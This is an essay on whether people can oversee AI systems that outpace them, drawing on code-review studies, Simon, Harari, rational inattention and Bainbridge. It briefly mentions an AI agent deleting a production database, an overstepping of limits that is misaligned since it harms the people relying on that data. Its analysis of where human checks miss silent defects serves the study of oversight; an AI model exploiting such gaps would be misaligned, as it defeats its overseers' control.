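# Human oversight of more capable algorithms, and the problem of knowing what to ignore

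## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means watching what an AI system does and stepping in before it causes harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that many fields now treat it as a critical, perhaps final, safeguard. It is an open question whether people can still oversee a system that works faster or knows more than they do, or reasons in a way they cannot follow.

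*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer at a large software company who faced a simple version of this problem. Programmers propose changes to shared code in a *pull request*, which a colleague reads and approves before the changes go in. With AI tools writing code, the requests came so fast and grew so large that he said he "could be spending 8 hours a day on nothing but code reviews". So he built an AI system to review them. It collects and ranks comments on the incoming requests, and he goes through its report himself. He hesitates to let it run every day without him, because reviewing code is his main way of knowing what is happening in the product.

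His colleagues have similar trouble. Newman et al. surveyed 2,590 developers at the company. Of those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers in several countries also reported more pull requests, and more low-effort ones from newcomers.

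*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used company logs to study a different, mid-sized firm, whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the pool of reviewers was 1.5 times as large, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%.

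The historian Yuval Noah Harari holds that power now lies in "knowing what to ignore", while regulators and companies assure people that a human supervisor keeps algorithmic decisions in check.

Human oversight involves knowing what to ignore because anyone who supervises more work than they can read has to choose what to leave unread. Suppose forty pull requests arrive in a day and each needs half an hour of careful reading, for a total of twenty hours. A reviewer with eight hours can read sixteen carefully or skim all forty. If one of the forty is dangerous and she picks her sixteen at random, she has a 40% chance of opening it. Over some weeks of random picking, she could estimate how often the work is bad, but she would miss most of the bad changes. To do better, she needs some idea of where to look. If she relies on software to rank the changes, the ranking strongly influences what she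 reviews, and she won't read a dangerous change ranked thirty-ninth.

Reviewers used to read a reliable colleague's code lightly and a beginner's code closely. Several of the developers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed said that this rough rule breaks down when they cannot tell how far the author engaged with what the AI wrote. One now reviews every request as closely as an intern's work. So reviewers face much more material while losing the cues that told them what they could safely ignore. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which requests may go in without a human review and to keep track of the code that humans no longer examine. They leave open how best to divide scarce human attention across AI output.

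### The working vocabulary

*Attention* means the limited time and mental effort a person can give to information. The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues reported spending six to ten hours a week on review, and time spent on one pull request can't be spent on another.

*Algorithmic curation* is software selecting, ordering or summarising what a person sees. A familiar example is a social media feed that puts one post at the top and another out of sight. An AI summary of a long pull request is also curation, since a reviewer who reads it may never see what it left out. Of the developers who answered questions about how they use AI in review, 79% used it to understand a pull request or guide their reading, 25% to decide which changes within a pull request deserved attention, and 13% to decide which pull requests to look at.

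Gaube and colleagues define *human oversight* as a deliberate arrangement in which an organisation assigns people to monitor a system and to intervene when risks call for it. Their example is a hospital tool for finding bleeding in CT scans of the head. Radiologists and emergency doctors use the tool to diagnose patients, while a senior radiologist audits the decisions and a safety officer watches whether the tool's accuracy drifts. A passing colleague who happens to spot a mistake helps the patient, but this is not oversight because the hospital did not assign that colleague to monitor the tool.

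*Effective oversight* makes harm less likely or less severe. Having a human supervisor is not enough. If the senior radiologist signs every report without reading it, the hospital's patients are no safer. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so creates an illusion of control.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it independently. For example, a doctor late in a shift might see "no bleeding" on the screen and move on without opening the image.

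*Appropriate reliance* means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It is a harder standard than avoiding automation bias. Suppose the CT tool is right on 95 scans out of 100. A doctor who accepts everything gets 95 right. A suspicious doctor who overrules the tool on 20 scans may correct all five of its errors but introduce 15 of her own, leaving 85 right. The number of *overrides* (human decisions to replace or stop what the system proposed) is therefore a poor measure of the quality of oversight unless we also know which proposals were wrong.

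An *AI agent* plans and carries out a series of actions with tools. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) excludes software that only completes a line of code as the programmer types. Given a bug to fix, an agent might search the files, edit several of them, run the tests and submit the pull request. Its supervisor therefore has to oversee its actions as well as its output. Unlike a bad paragraph in a draft, an action can do damage before anyone reviews it, as happened when an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database.

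### Volume, skill and reasoning that nobody can follow

A system can surpass its user in at least three ways, and the remedies differ. People often don't specify which one they mean.

The system may produce more than the user can read. This is a problem of *volume*, like coming back from holiday to four hundred e-mails. You can handle each message, but you don't have time for them all, so a second person would help.

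The system may also be better at the task than the user, which is a problem of *skill*. A casual chess player who asks a strong program for a move cannot tell whether it is the best one, even with a whole afternoon to examine it, and another casual player would not help much. But checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. Someone who could never have worked out the combination to a safe can see that it opens the door. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about how often this is true of real work.

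The remaining possibility is *unfollowable reasoning*. A bank's software refuses a loan and gives the loan officer a score. She may judge borrowers as well as the software does, and she has only this one file to review, but she cannot tell whether the refusal rests on missed payments or on the applicant's postcode. She can compare the software's refusals with how similar borrowers fared over the years, but that won't show her which step, if any, went wrong in this case.

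Real cases mix the three. Code review is mostly a volume problem, but 27% of the developers who answered the question told Newman and colleagues that they had seen subtly incorrect code in about half or more of their recent reviews. Such code can pass its automatic tests and still need a specialist to see the harm. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the intended bug but would have damaged the way nearly everyone views their mail. His team noticed only after the change was merged. The reasons for a change can also get lost. Among respondents, 49% said it had become more common for people to be unable to explain or justify their own changes, while 26% said it had become less common.

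This distinction affects what each kind of evidence can show. An experiment that gives a judge one question and plenty of time can test the effect of a more skilled AI, but not the effect of volume. Logs of overworked reviewers can't isolate the effect of the AI's skill, because nobody knows what the same people would have caught with less to review.

### How capable the systems are

The most often quoted figure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR has agents attempt over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. METR's May 2026 estimate for an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos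 Preview was at least 16 hours. When METR added the model to its chart on 8 May, it noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, according to the log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The 16-hour figure is how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a supervisor may receive two working days' worth of material in much less than two days. At the 50% horizon, half of the attempts fail. METR can find the failures because it chose tasks that a computer can score, but most supervisors can't choose their tasks that way.

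Equal proportional gains in time horizon can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

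Newer results, from November 2026, separate work that is easy to check from work that is not. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that when AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful.

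Companies report lower AI performance on their own work than the benchmark suggests. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four human hours in October, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam takes such data as proof that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

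Naam is right that a 16-hour horizon on tidy tasks does not mean an agent can do 16 hours of ordinary office work. This is only partly good news for the supervisor, because OpenAI's estimate doubled in seven months. Also, people would stop using an agent that nearly always fails, so one that succeeds about half the time on real tasks arguably needs more checking.

### The kinds of evidence

Much of the writing on oversight is theory. Theory can describe what a supervisor would need to succeed, as the framework of Gaube and colleagues does, but it cannot show that real people manage it under time pressure. Dhanorkar and colleagues complain that the field consists largely of such conceptual work and controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

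The great advantage of controlled laboratory experiments is that the researcher knows the right answer and can randomly assign people to work with or without the AI. Their usual weakness is that they differ from the real job. A volunteer in an hour-long session, with no patient at risk, may check the AI's work more or less carefully than a professional would.

Field experiments randomly vary part of a service that people already use, such as the order of posts in a feed. They capture real behaviour, but measure only outcomes that a platform can log or a questionnaire can record, usually over weeks or months, and the results might differ on another platform. Clinical trials and similar tests of working systems can track the final outcome for the patient or the case, but they are slow, and the hospital may be running different software by the time the results appear.

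Records of deployed systems cover long periods and real stakes, but nobody assigned anything at random. The logs that He and colleagues analysed span 28 months, yet the estimated effect of adopting AI on a developer's output ranges from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. The share of changes that engineers later had to reverse did not rise, even as human review decreased. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not suddenly drop, not that the lost reviews were unnecessary, because reversals are a crude measure that can miss defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain.

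Surveys and interviews can capture things that logs can't, such as fatigue or the feeling of having skimmed, but their results depend on who answers. Newman and colleagues recruited most of their 24 interviewees from the people with the heaviest review loads, and these interviewees complained of seeing the same mistakes repeatedly. In the broader survey, which about 9% of the invited developers answered, more people said that repeated mistakes had become rarer (32%) than said they had become more common (24%). Reviewers also can't report the errors they approved and never learned about, which is an important gap for studying oversight.

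## Why abundant information may give power to those who select it

In a talk titled *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Herbert Simon (1971) discussed organisations that receive more information than they can use. He used his neighbours' rabbits to illustrate the problem. The neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female, and soon had a great many. As the rabbits multiply, lettuce becomes scarce, and somebody has to divide it among them. Information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" and a need to share out that attention well.

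Readers therefore bear most of the burden of information. The blog Conversable Economist reprints the passage in which Simon suggests that his friends work out what the *New York Times* costs them, including the time they spend reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, though not enough to make them cancel. Similarly, if a manager spends an hour writing a memo to 1,000 employees and each takes five minutes to read it, the reading takes 83 hours in total. The manager decides whether to send the memo but spends little of the total time, so offices tend to get too many memos.

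Simon concluded from this that a new computer system or department will reduce the load on everybody else only if it takes in more of the information they used to receive than it puts out. *Information and Attention* (2025) quotes his two ways of doing this. The system can store material that others would have had to receive, or turn it into something that takes less time to read. Simon thought designers should start with what a system would withhold, though they usually started with what it would supply. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, reproduces his example of a foreign office whose teletype machines fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office bought much faster printers, apparently without considering whether the minister could read any faster.

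### An office with a thousand items a day

Suppose an office receives 1,000 items a day, has time to read 50, and 20 of the 1,000 are important. If the staff pick their 50 at random, they will read one important item on an average day, and none on about one day in three. If a clerk or a program instead picks 50 that include 16 of the 20, the staff will see sixteen times as many important items as they would on average by picking at random, without reading any more.

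A system that breaks Simon's rule makes the overload worse. If it adds 200 alerts without replacing any of the existing 1,000 items, the staff have 1,200 items but can still read only 50, so the chance that they read any given item falls from 5% to about 4%.

Following the rule is not enough, however, because a system's value to the office depends on which items it withholds, and the rule covers only how many. A machine that threw away 950 items at random would take in far more than it put out, but the staff would be back to one important item a day.

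Selection gives power to whoever sets the filter, because the staff can check few of the items it rejects. The good filter still misses four important items a day, among the 950 that nobody reads. If the staff use ten of their fifty readings to check rejected items, they will find a missed one about every 24 working days. Suppose the person who set up the filter also set it to reject complaints about one supplier, and one such complaint arrives each week. At ten checks a day, the staff would find one roughly every two years, so that person could keep the office ignorant of the supplier's failings without forbidding anyone to complain.

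Simon treated filtering mainly as a matter of good design, but the two scholars who replied to his talk were warier. According to Caulfield, the political scientist Karl Deutsch wanted organisations to accept some duplication so that a single bottleneck could not remove relevant information. In the office, two independent filters that each find 16 of the 20 important items would together find about 19. But because their lists would only partly overlap, the staff would have to read about 86 items instead of 50. If both filters tended to miss the same important items, the second would add reading but find few that the first had missed.

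The economist Martin Shubik pointed out that a swindler can cheat ordinary shareholders by giving them financial details and footnotes they don't understand. The shareholders remain uninformed even though such a report leaves nothing out.

Much of the later research on organisations is about who directs whose attention. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and organizations* describes a 1954 study by Simon and others of the accounting departments of seven organisations. Managers used the accounts to see whether they were doing well and to decide which problems to look into. Figures that were out of line drew them to a particular part of the business, so whoever decides what counts as out of line influences how managers spend their time. Pay also directs attention. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that higher pay for one task draws a worker's attention away from the others. A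 code reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of requests she closes has a reason to check each one less carefully.

### Censorship by flooding

Harari's version is more political. In a passage of *Homo Deus* quoted by the education company Studiosity, he writes that censors used to block information, but in the twenty-first century they flood people with irrelevant information so that people waste time on side issues. He argues that power used to mean having access to data and now means knowing what to ignore. He made the point again when he presented *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. In the publisher's transcript, *In a world deluged by irrelevant information, clarity is power*, the flood consists of "disinformation and distractions".

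*Flooding* means producing large amounts of material, which can all be true, so that other material goes unnoticed. Suppose a ministry wants a report about a poisoned well to go unnoticed. It could deny the report, but a journalist could test the denial. Or it could publish 300 accurate press releases in the same week. Fact-checkers would have nothing to correct, and a reader who opened ten of the 301 documents at random would have about a 3% chance of seeing the report.

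Harari adds that most people can't investigate the great questions of the day because they have to work, take care of their children or look after elderly parents. Too much information therefore hurts people unequally, since a company can pay someone to read for it but a nurse with two children usually can't.

However, Harari's slogan about "knowing what to ignore" applies both to people who filter information for themselves and to people who filter it for others. A woman who knows which 950 items to skip protects herself, but only filtering for others supports his claim about power, because someone who decides which 950 items a thousand other people will skip has power over them.

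Harari argues that information holds large groups together whether or not it is true, and that such groups often rely on fictions. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union were very powerful in spite of their delusions. In *Nexus* (2024), he attacks what he calls the naive view of information, that enough information leads to truth, and truth leads to power and wisdom. The Economist's *The information wars are about to get worse, Yuval Noah Harari argues* traces this view to John Milton, who argued in 1644 that people should be free to publish everything because truth would win an open contest. Harari's argument makes the problem worse than Simon's, because a selector in Harari's networks may do well by passing on whatever keeps the members loyal, while Simon's office wants to find the 20 items that matter but lacks the time.

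Two regimes can show that delusion and power sometimes go together, but not how often. Harari himself describes the best case for the naive view. By collecting information about germs, health services learn what causes diseases and find better treatments. In *Why advanced societies fall for mass delusion* he also concedes that an atom bomb will not explode if its builders ignore physics, although knowing the facts is not enough to get many people to build one. Bomb-makers discover their mistakes much sooner than voters, who may never discover theirs. Those who select information therefore probably have the most freedom where people get no prompt, clear result that would expose a bad selection.

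The American legal scholar Tim Wu turned the idea into a legal argument in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2017). American courts built much of their free-speech law when reaching a large audience was expensive and the main danger was a government that punished speakers. Speech is now cheap and listeners' attention is scarce, so a government or its supporters can use speech to attack a critic, either with abuse that frightens the critic into silence or with propaganda that drowns the critic out. The First Amendment limits the government's power to forbid speech and does little about either tactic. Wu is right about this gap, but filling it is risky, because a court or ministry that decided which speech is only there to drown out other speech would itself gain great power to select what people hear.

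### When ignoring is sensible

In a 1978 passage that McCarty (2004) quotes in *17.591 infoglut*, Simon wrote that he knew of no systematic theory that treated attention, instead of information, as the scarce resource. Economists now have one. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review the work that followed a 2003 paper by Christopher Sims. Its starting point is that people can't take in everything available to them but can choose what to look at and how closely. They choose so as to get the largest value of

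expected benefit of the decision − λ × information processed.

Here λ (lambda) is the cost of attention per unit of information. The amount of information processed is how much looking reduces a person's uncertainty on average.

Take an employer who must accept or reject a job applicant. The applicant is worth x to her, and turning the applicant away is worth R. If she has no reason beforehand to expect x to be above R or below it, the theory gives the probability that she hires as

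P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − R)/λ)).

When λ is 0.25, she hires the better applicant 98% of the time if the gap between the two is one unit, and 60% of the time if it is 0.1, so most of her mistakes are small. If λ rises to 1, the two figures fall to 73% and 52%. In this model, a flood of information raises λ. Whoever causes the flood doesn't have to change anyone's mind, because people rely more on what they already believed, or on chance, when the facts are harder to learn.

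The employer may also stop reading applications altogether. In one example from Maćkowiak and colleagues, each applicant is worth either half a unit more or half a unit less than the alternative. Once the employer expects about nine in ten applicants to be better than the alternative, she hires everyone without reading anything. By the same mathematics, doubling the stakes raises that cut-off from about 90% to about 99%.

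A supervisor who believes that a system is right 95 times out of 100 may be acting sensibly when she approves its decisions without reading them, given the effort of checking and what she stands to lose from an error. But if a patient or borrower bears most of the loss, she has too little at stake to check as carefully as she should. Oversight can then fail even if she is neither lazy nor biased.

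There is some field evidence that people ration attention in this way. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe an experiment by Bartoš and others (2016) with employers and landlords. An employer who rejects most applicants has little reason to read a CV closely when it comes from a group she thinks poorly of. A landlord who accepts most applicants has the opposite incentive, so he looks hardest at the people he distrusts. Both habits make rejection more likely for the group with the bad reputation, so it can be sensible for an employer to ignore a CV and still unfair to the applicant.

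Politics can go wrong in a similar way even when nobody floods voters with information. In a model by Matějka and Tabellini, voters follow the issues on which they have most at stake. Politicians then favour small groups that will notice the benefit, and spend too little on things that help everyone slightly.

Maćkowiak and colleagues expect the theory to fit repeated decisions with plenty of information, such as those of a personnel manager who goes through hundreds of CVs a day and has learned where to look. They expect it to fit badly in cases like that of a driver who sees the car in front burst a tyre and spin. A false belief does extra damage because it affects where people look as well as what they conclude. A supervisor who wrongly thinks a system is safe will gather little of the evidence that could change her mind.

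The purest form of the theory also assumes that people can get information in any form they like. Someone who reads a ranked feed or an AI summary does not have this freedom, because the company behind the product has made many of the choices. Withholding material does not prove manipulation, however. The review cites work by Lipnowski and others in which a well-meaning adviser leaves some things out so that an inattentive reader will take in the rest.

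### Has abundance replaced scarcity?

Harari's contrast between ancient and modern power is too simple. States still classify documents, and AI companies guard their training data and the inner workings of their best models. Computing power is scarce enough that few organisations can train such models. Harari (2017) made a similar point in a Carnegie Council talk, also titled *Homo Deus*, when he called data the most valuable thing in the world and complained that people were giving it to Facebook in exchange for funny cat videos.

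His best defence is that hoarded data is worth much more to someone who can select from it. In the same talk he imagined Facebook deciding an American election, which would require finding perhaps 100,000 undecided voters in Pennsylvania and knowing what to say to each. The data would be valuable because it would let a campaign ignore nearly everybody else. He also described Israeli surveillance of Palestinians, in which, he said, software searches phone calls and drone footage for a break in someone's routine. An army that recorded every call would learn little if it had to listen to them all.

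This defence supports only part of the claim. Selection adds to the power of those who hold scarce things but hasn't replaced it. A better filter can help a supervisor who has too much to read, but if a company refuses to show her the records of what its system did, no ranking of the remaining documents will make up for the missing records.

A historian could object that information overload is centuries old. In *Too Much to Know* (2010), Ann Blair shows that European scholars complained of having too many books long before computers, and in some cases before printing. They coped with indexes, collections of excerpts, reference books and note-taking systems. Conversable Economist quotes Simon, too, saying that people had ways of dealing with overload before television, when much of their information came from neighbours who told tall tales. His father, for example, had taught him never to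 sign anything in the presence of a salesman.

The history is strong evidence that information was abundant long before the twenty-first century. It also supports the idea that readers with too much material come to depend on selectors, since the compiler of a book of excerpts decided what busy readers would know of the originals. But selectors now work differently. Every buyer of a printed collection got the same excerpts, so readers could compare them with the originals and warn others, whereas a feed can show each person something different and change it within hours. Simon's father's rule also depended on the salesman going home, but posts keep coming.

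The objection I find hardest to answer on Harari's behalf is about choice.

Selecting information gives people power only if their readers can't easily switch to another selector. If the office's staff can quickly replace a filter they dislike, whoever runs it has to serve them well to keep them.

This objection is sometimes correct. A person whose restaurant guide keeps sending her to bad restaurants will soon buy another guide. But people have to notice that a selector is bad before they leave it, and the office in the example would need about two years to find one hidden complaint. Comparing selectors also takes attention, which readers already lack. Many readers can't switch at all, such as an employee whose cases are ranked by software she can't replace, or a citizen whose letter goes through a filter the ministry chose. The selector's power is therefore probably greatest where errors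 stay hidden and switching is difficult, and it may be slight elsewhere.

### What the theory predicts

If selection matters as much as Simon's argument implies, changing only the order of the material should change what people read, even when all of it remains available. The effect should be small for someone who has 60 items and time to read 50, and large for someone who has 1,000 items and the same amount of time. Harari's claim also requires that reading different things changes what people believe and decide, which it may not. Field experiments on ranked feeds can measure both effects.

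A government that uses flooding to hide embarrassing news would publish more when such news appears, and much of the extra material would change the subject instead of answering critics. Records of state campaigns can show whether this happens. Even a large flood would have failed if readers still found the embarrassing news as often as they would have without it.

Rational inattention predicts that supervisors will check a system less as its reputation improves and more when they have more to lose. The errors they miss should mostly be in cases that look routine. A second, independent selector should help, but only if people have time to read what it adds. An experimenter could test these predictions by planting known errors in a stream of work, then separately varying the volume of work, how the items are ranked and the supervisors' stakes. If supervisors caught the same share of errors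 at every volume and under every ranking, the theory would be wrong about them.

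## What a person needs to supervise a system they cannot follow

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation changes the work of factory and aircraft operators. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators the tasks they don't know how to automate, such as taking over when something goes wrong. As a result, operators seldom run the plant or fly the aircraft except when doing so is hardest.

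Operators get out of practice when they only watch a process. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sets it swinging. After a long time without practice, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. He may also have to act before he knows what is going on. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm may not have that time.

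The first people to supervise automated plants had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge pointed out that later generations would not have the skills they gained from this. The same could happen in code review. A programmer who has spent ten years fixing her own mistakes knows what to look for in an AI's code, but a beginner who has only ever approved such code may never learn.

Even a highly motivated person can't monitor a screen effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can monitor it instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. This evidence comes from tasks where little happens, so it applies less to a reviewer with forty pull requests, who has too much to look at.

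Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The operator can't recheck the decisions as fast as the computer makes them, so he can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company thought too poor for the job.

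Her remedies all have drawbacks. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. Designers could make the computer decide slowly and simply enough for people to follow, even if a more efficient method existed. They could also make failures obvious, because an automatic controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

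### Four conditions for the supervisor

Bainbridge's paper is mostly about operators whose job people could once do by hand. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a more general account that also covers a supervisor who could never have done the system's work. They hold that a supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

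The supervisor needs *causal power*, the ability to change what the system does or what happens as a result. With a factory robot, she may need a stop button. With software that recommends university applicants, being able to disregard the recommendation may be enough. She only appears to have this power if the stop button doesn't work or the office ignores her objections.

The supervisor needs *epistemic access*, meaning an adequate understanding of the situation. She has to understand enough to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it, but she may be unsure or even ignorant about the rest.

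She also needs *self-control*, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. A supervisor lacks it if she is badly sleep-deprived or if her job is so dull that her mind inevitably wanders.

Finally, she needs *fitting intentions*, meaning that she has to want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees an admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. A more ordinary case is a personnel manager who has to keep the hiring software fair and also invite only the best candidates. If fairness requires inviting people who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict.

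According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. A company that gives a supervisor no real power, or too little information, therefore cannot fairly blame her for the harm she fails to prevent.

The conditions can affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of moral responsibility in human oversight, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash. The finding is about how people felt, so it doesn't show that they supervised any worse. Measures that help with one condition can harm another. A supervisor who has to write a report each time she overrides the system may pay closer attention, but she may also approve a decision she doubts because she can't explain her doubt. This is especially likely when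 she can't follow the system's reasoning.

The condition about understanding is the least informative. Sterz and colleagues say that a supervisor knows enough if she knows enough to achieve her aims, which is nearly circular. They are vague on purpose, because a factory and a court require different knowledge. Their list is therefore more useful for explaining why oversight failed than for predicting whether it will succeed. The conditions also have to hold for each piece of work. The reviewer who has time to read 16 of her 40 pull requests may meet all four conditions for those 16, but she knows almost nothing about the other 24.

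### Control without watching every decision

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven approached the problem through the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018 they proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", neither of which requires a person to approve each decision.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. If a commander would call off an attack because there are children in a building, the weapon has to respond to their presence too. A system can seem to track the right thing without doing so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified them all correctly, but it relied on the background, since most of the wolves stood in snow, and would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

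The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition fails because no single person both knows the limits and accepts responsibility.

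On this view, an operator who can't follow the system may still be part of a well-controlled arrangement. Engineers can also make the system's task easier. For example, a city could give automated cars their own lanes so that they never meet cyclists. But this kind of control doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions, so preventing harm also requires fitting intentions, which Sterz and colleagues include in their list.

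### Aims and layers

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces harm. They turn these ideas into a framework for organisations that distinguishes three aims, each more demanding than the last.

In a *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. She has to know the current situation and be able to do the task herself, so Bainbridge's problems apply in full.

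*Error detection* means recognising a bad output and deciding whether to override it. This doesn't always take the skill to produce a good one.

*Synergy* means the person and the system together do better than either does alone. Suppose a tool reads 95 of 100 scans correctly and a doctor reads 90 correctly on her own. If she corrects three of the tool's five errors and wrongly overrules it once, they get 97 right together. If she corrects three but wrongly overrules it four times, they get 94, which is worse than the tool alone.

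The framework also divides oversight into at least three layers. In *real-time* oversight, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient before it does harm. In *systemic* oversight, a developer tracks the tool's results across many patients and retrains the tool if those results get worse. In *compliance* oversight, an officer enforces rules and contracts, for instance by using patient reports to demand retraining.

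These layers matter a great deal for systems that people can't follow. A doctor who can't tell whether the tool is wrong about one scan might still see from 5,000 scans with confirmed diagnoses that it misses bleeding in older patients. The hospital could then stop using it for them, but too late for those whose bleeding it had already missed. Systemic oversight can therefore replace real-time oversight only where the first errors are tolerable.

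Gaube and colleagues also list what each layer needs to work. The relevant signs must be available, and the supervisor must notice them and interpret them correctly. She then needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible in the time she has. Where many AI agents interact, real-time oversight may be impossible, so Gaube and colleagues suggest designers may have to build limits into the system before anyone uses it.

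The framework was tried on paper in four fields: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down everybody's role revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. This is useful, but the exercise doesn't show that organisations using the framework cause less harm.

### When checking one decision pays

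A supervisor who meets every condition still has to choose which decisions are worth checking. Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong, d the chance that she recognises the error if there is one, L the loss she avoids by catching it, and c the value of the time checking takes.

If she doesn't check, the expected loss is p × L. If she checks, she misses a share 1 − d of the errors, so the expected loss is p × (1 − d) × L, and she also pays c. Checking is the cheaper choice when

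p × d × L > c.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system's output is wrong 5% of the time (p), a check catches 80% of errors (d), an uncaught error loses $500 (L), and each check costs $10 (c). The expected gain from checking is 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20, which is more than the check costs, so the supervisor should check. Now suppose a better system lowers p to 1%, but its remaining errors are harder to see, so d falls to 40%. The expected gain is then 0.01 × 0.4 × $500 = $2, which is less than the check costs, so she should not check.

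If the better system makes 10,000 decisions, about 100 will be wrong, at a total loss of $50,000. Checking them all would cost $100,000 and catch about 40 errors, saving $20,000. It therefore makes sense to leave each decision unchecked, even though about 100 errors will go through.

A better system has a lower p, and often a lower d too, because developers tend to fix the errors that people notice. Those that remain are more often *silent defects*, errors in AI work that pass the visible checks, such as code that passes its tests but damages something the tests don't cover. The fall in d matters as much as the fall in p. If the system still made errors 5% of the time but the supervisor recognised only 40% of them, the gain would be $10, the same as the cost of the check. But d can also rise, for instance if a developer makes the system show its sources.

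The condition leaves out the supervisor's own mistakes. Suppose that in the first example she wrongly overrules 2% of the correct decisions, and each mistake also costs $500. These mistakes cost an average of $9.50 per decision, so the gain drops from $20 to $10.50 and checking barely pays.

It also leaves open whose loss counts. If the company loses $500 from an error but the reviewer feels only $100 of it, her gain from checking is $4 and she will skip the check that the company wants. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict mathematically. The workers in the model are rational and have no automation bias, but some still hand over too much and check too little from the employer's point of view. A tiny difference in how well two workers spot errors can lead one to do the whole task by hand and the other to give it to the AI and check the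 result. In the model, AI raises the value of people who are good at checking and can lower the value of others, even where it makes the task more likely to succeed.

People can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up an error. In one example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if it gets out. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. A well-informed worker should check each draft for about 12 minutes if 10% are defective, and for about 4 minutes if 2% are. In both cases, about 0.85% of the drafts go out with a defect. This is because she stops when another minute of searching is no longer worthwhile, and that point depends on how fast she finds defects and how much time they take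 to repair or deal with later, not on how good the AI was. A better AI therefore saves her time without improving the finished work, until it is so good that she stops checking.

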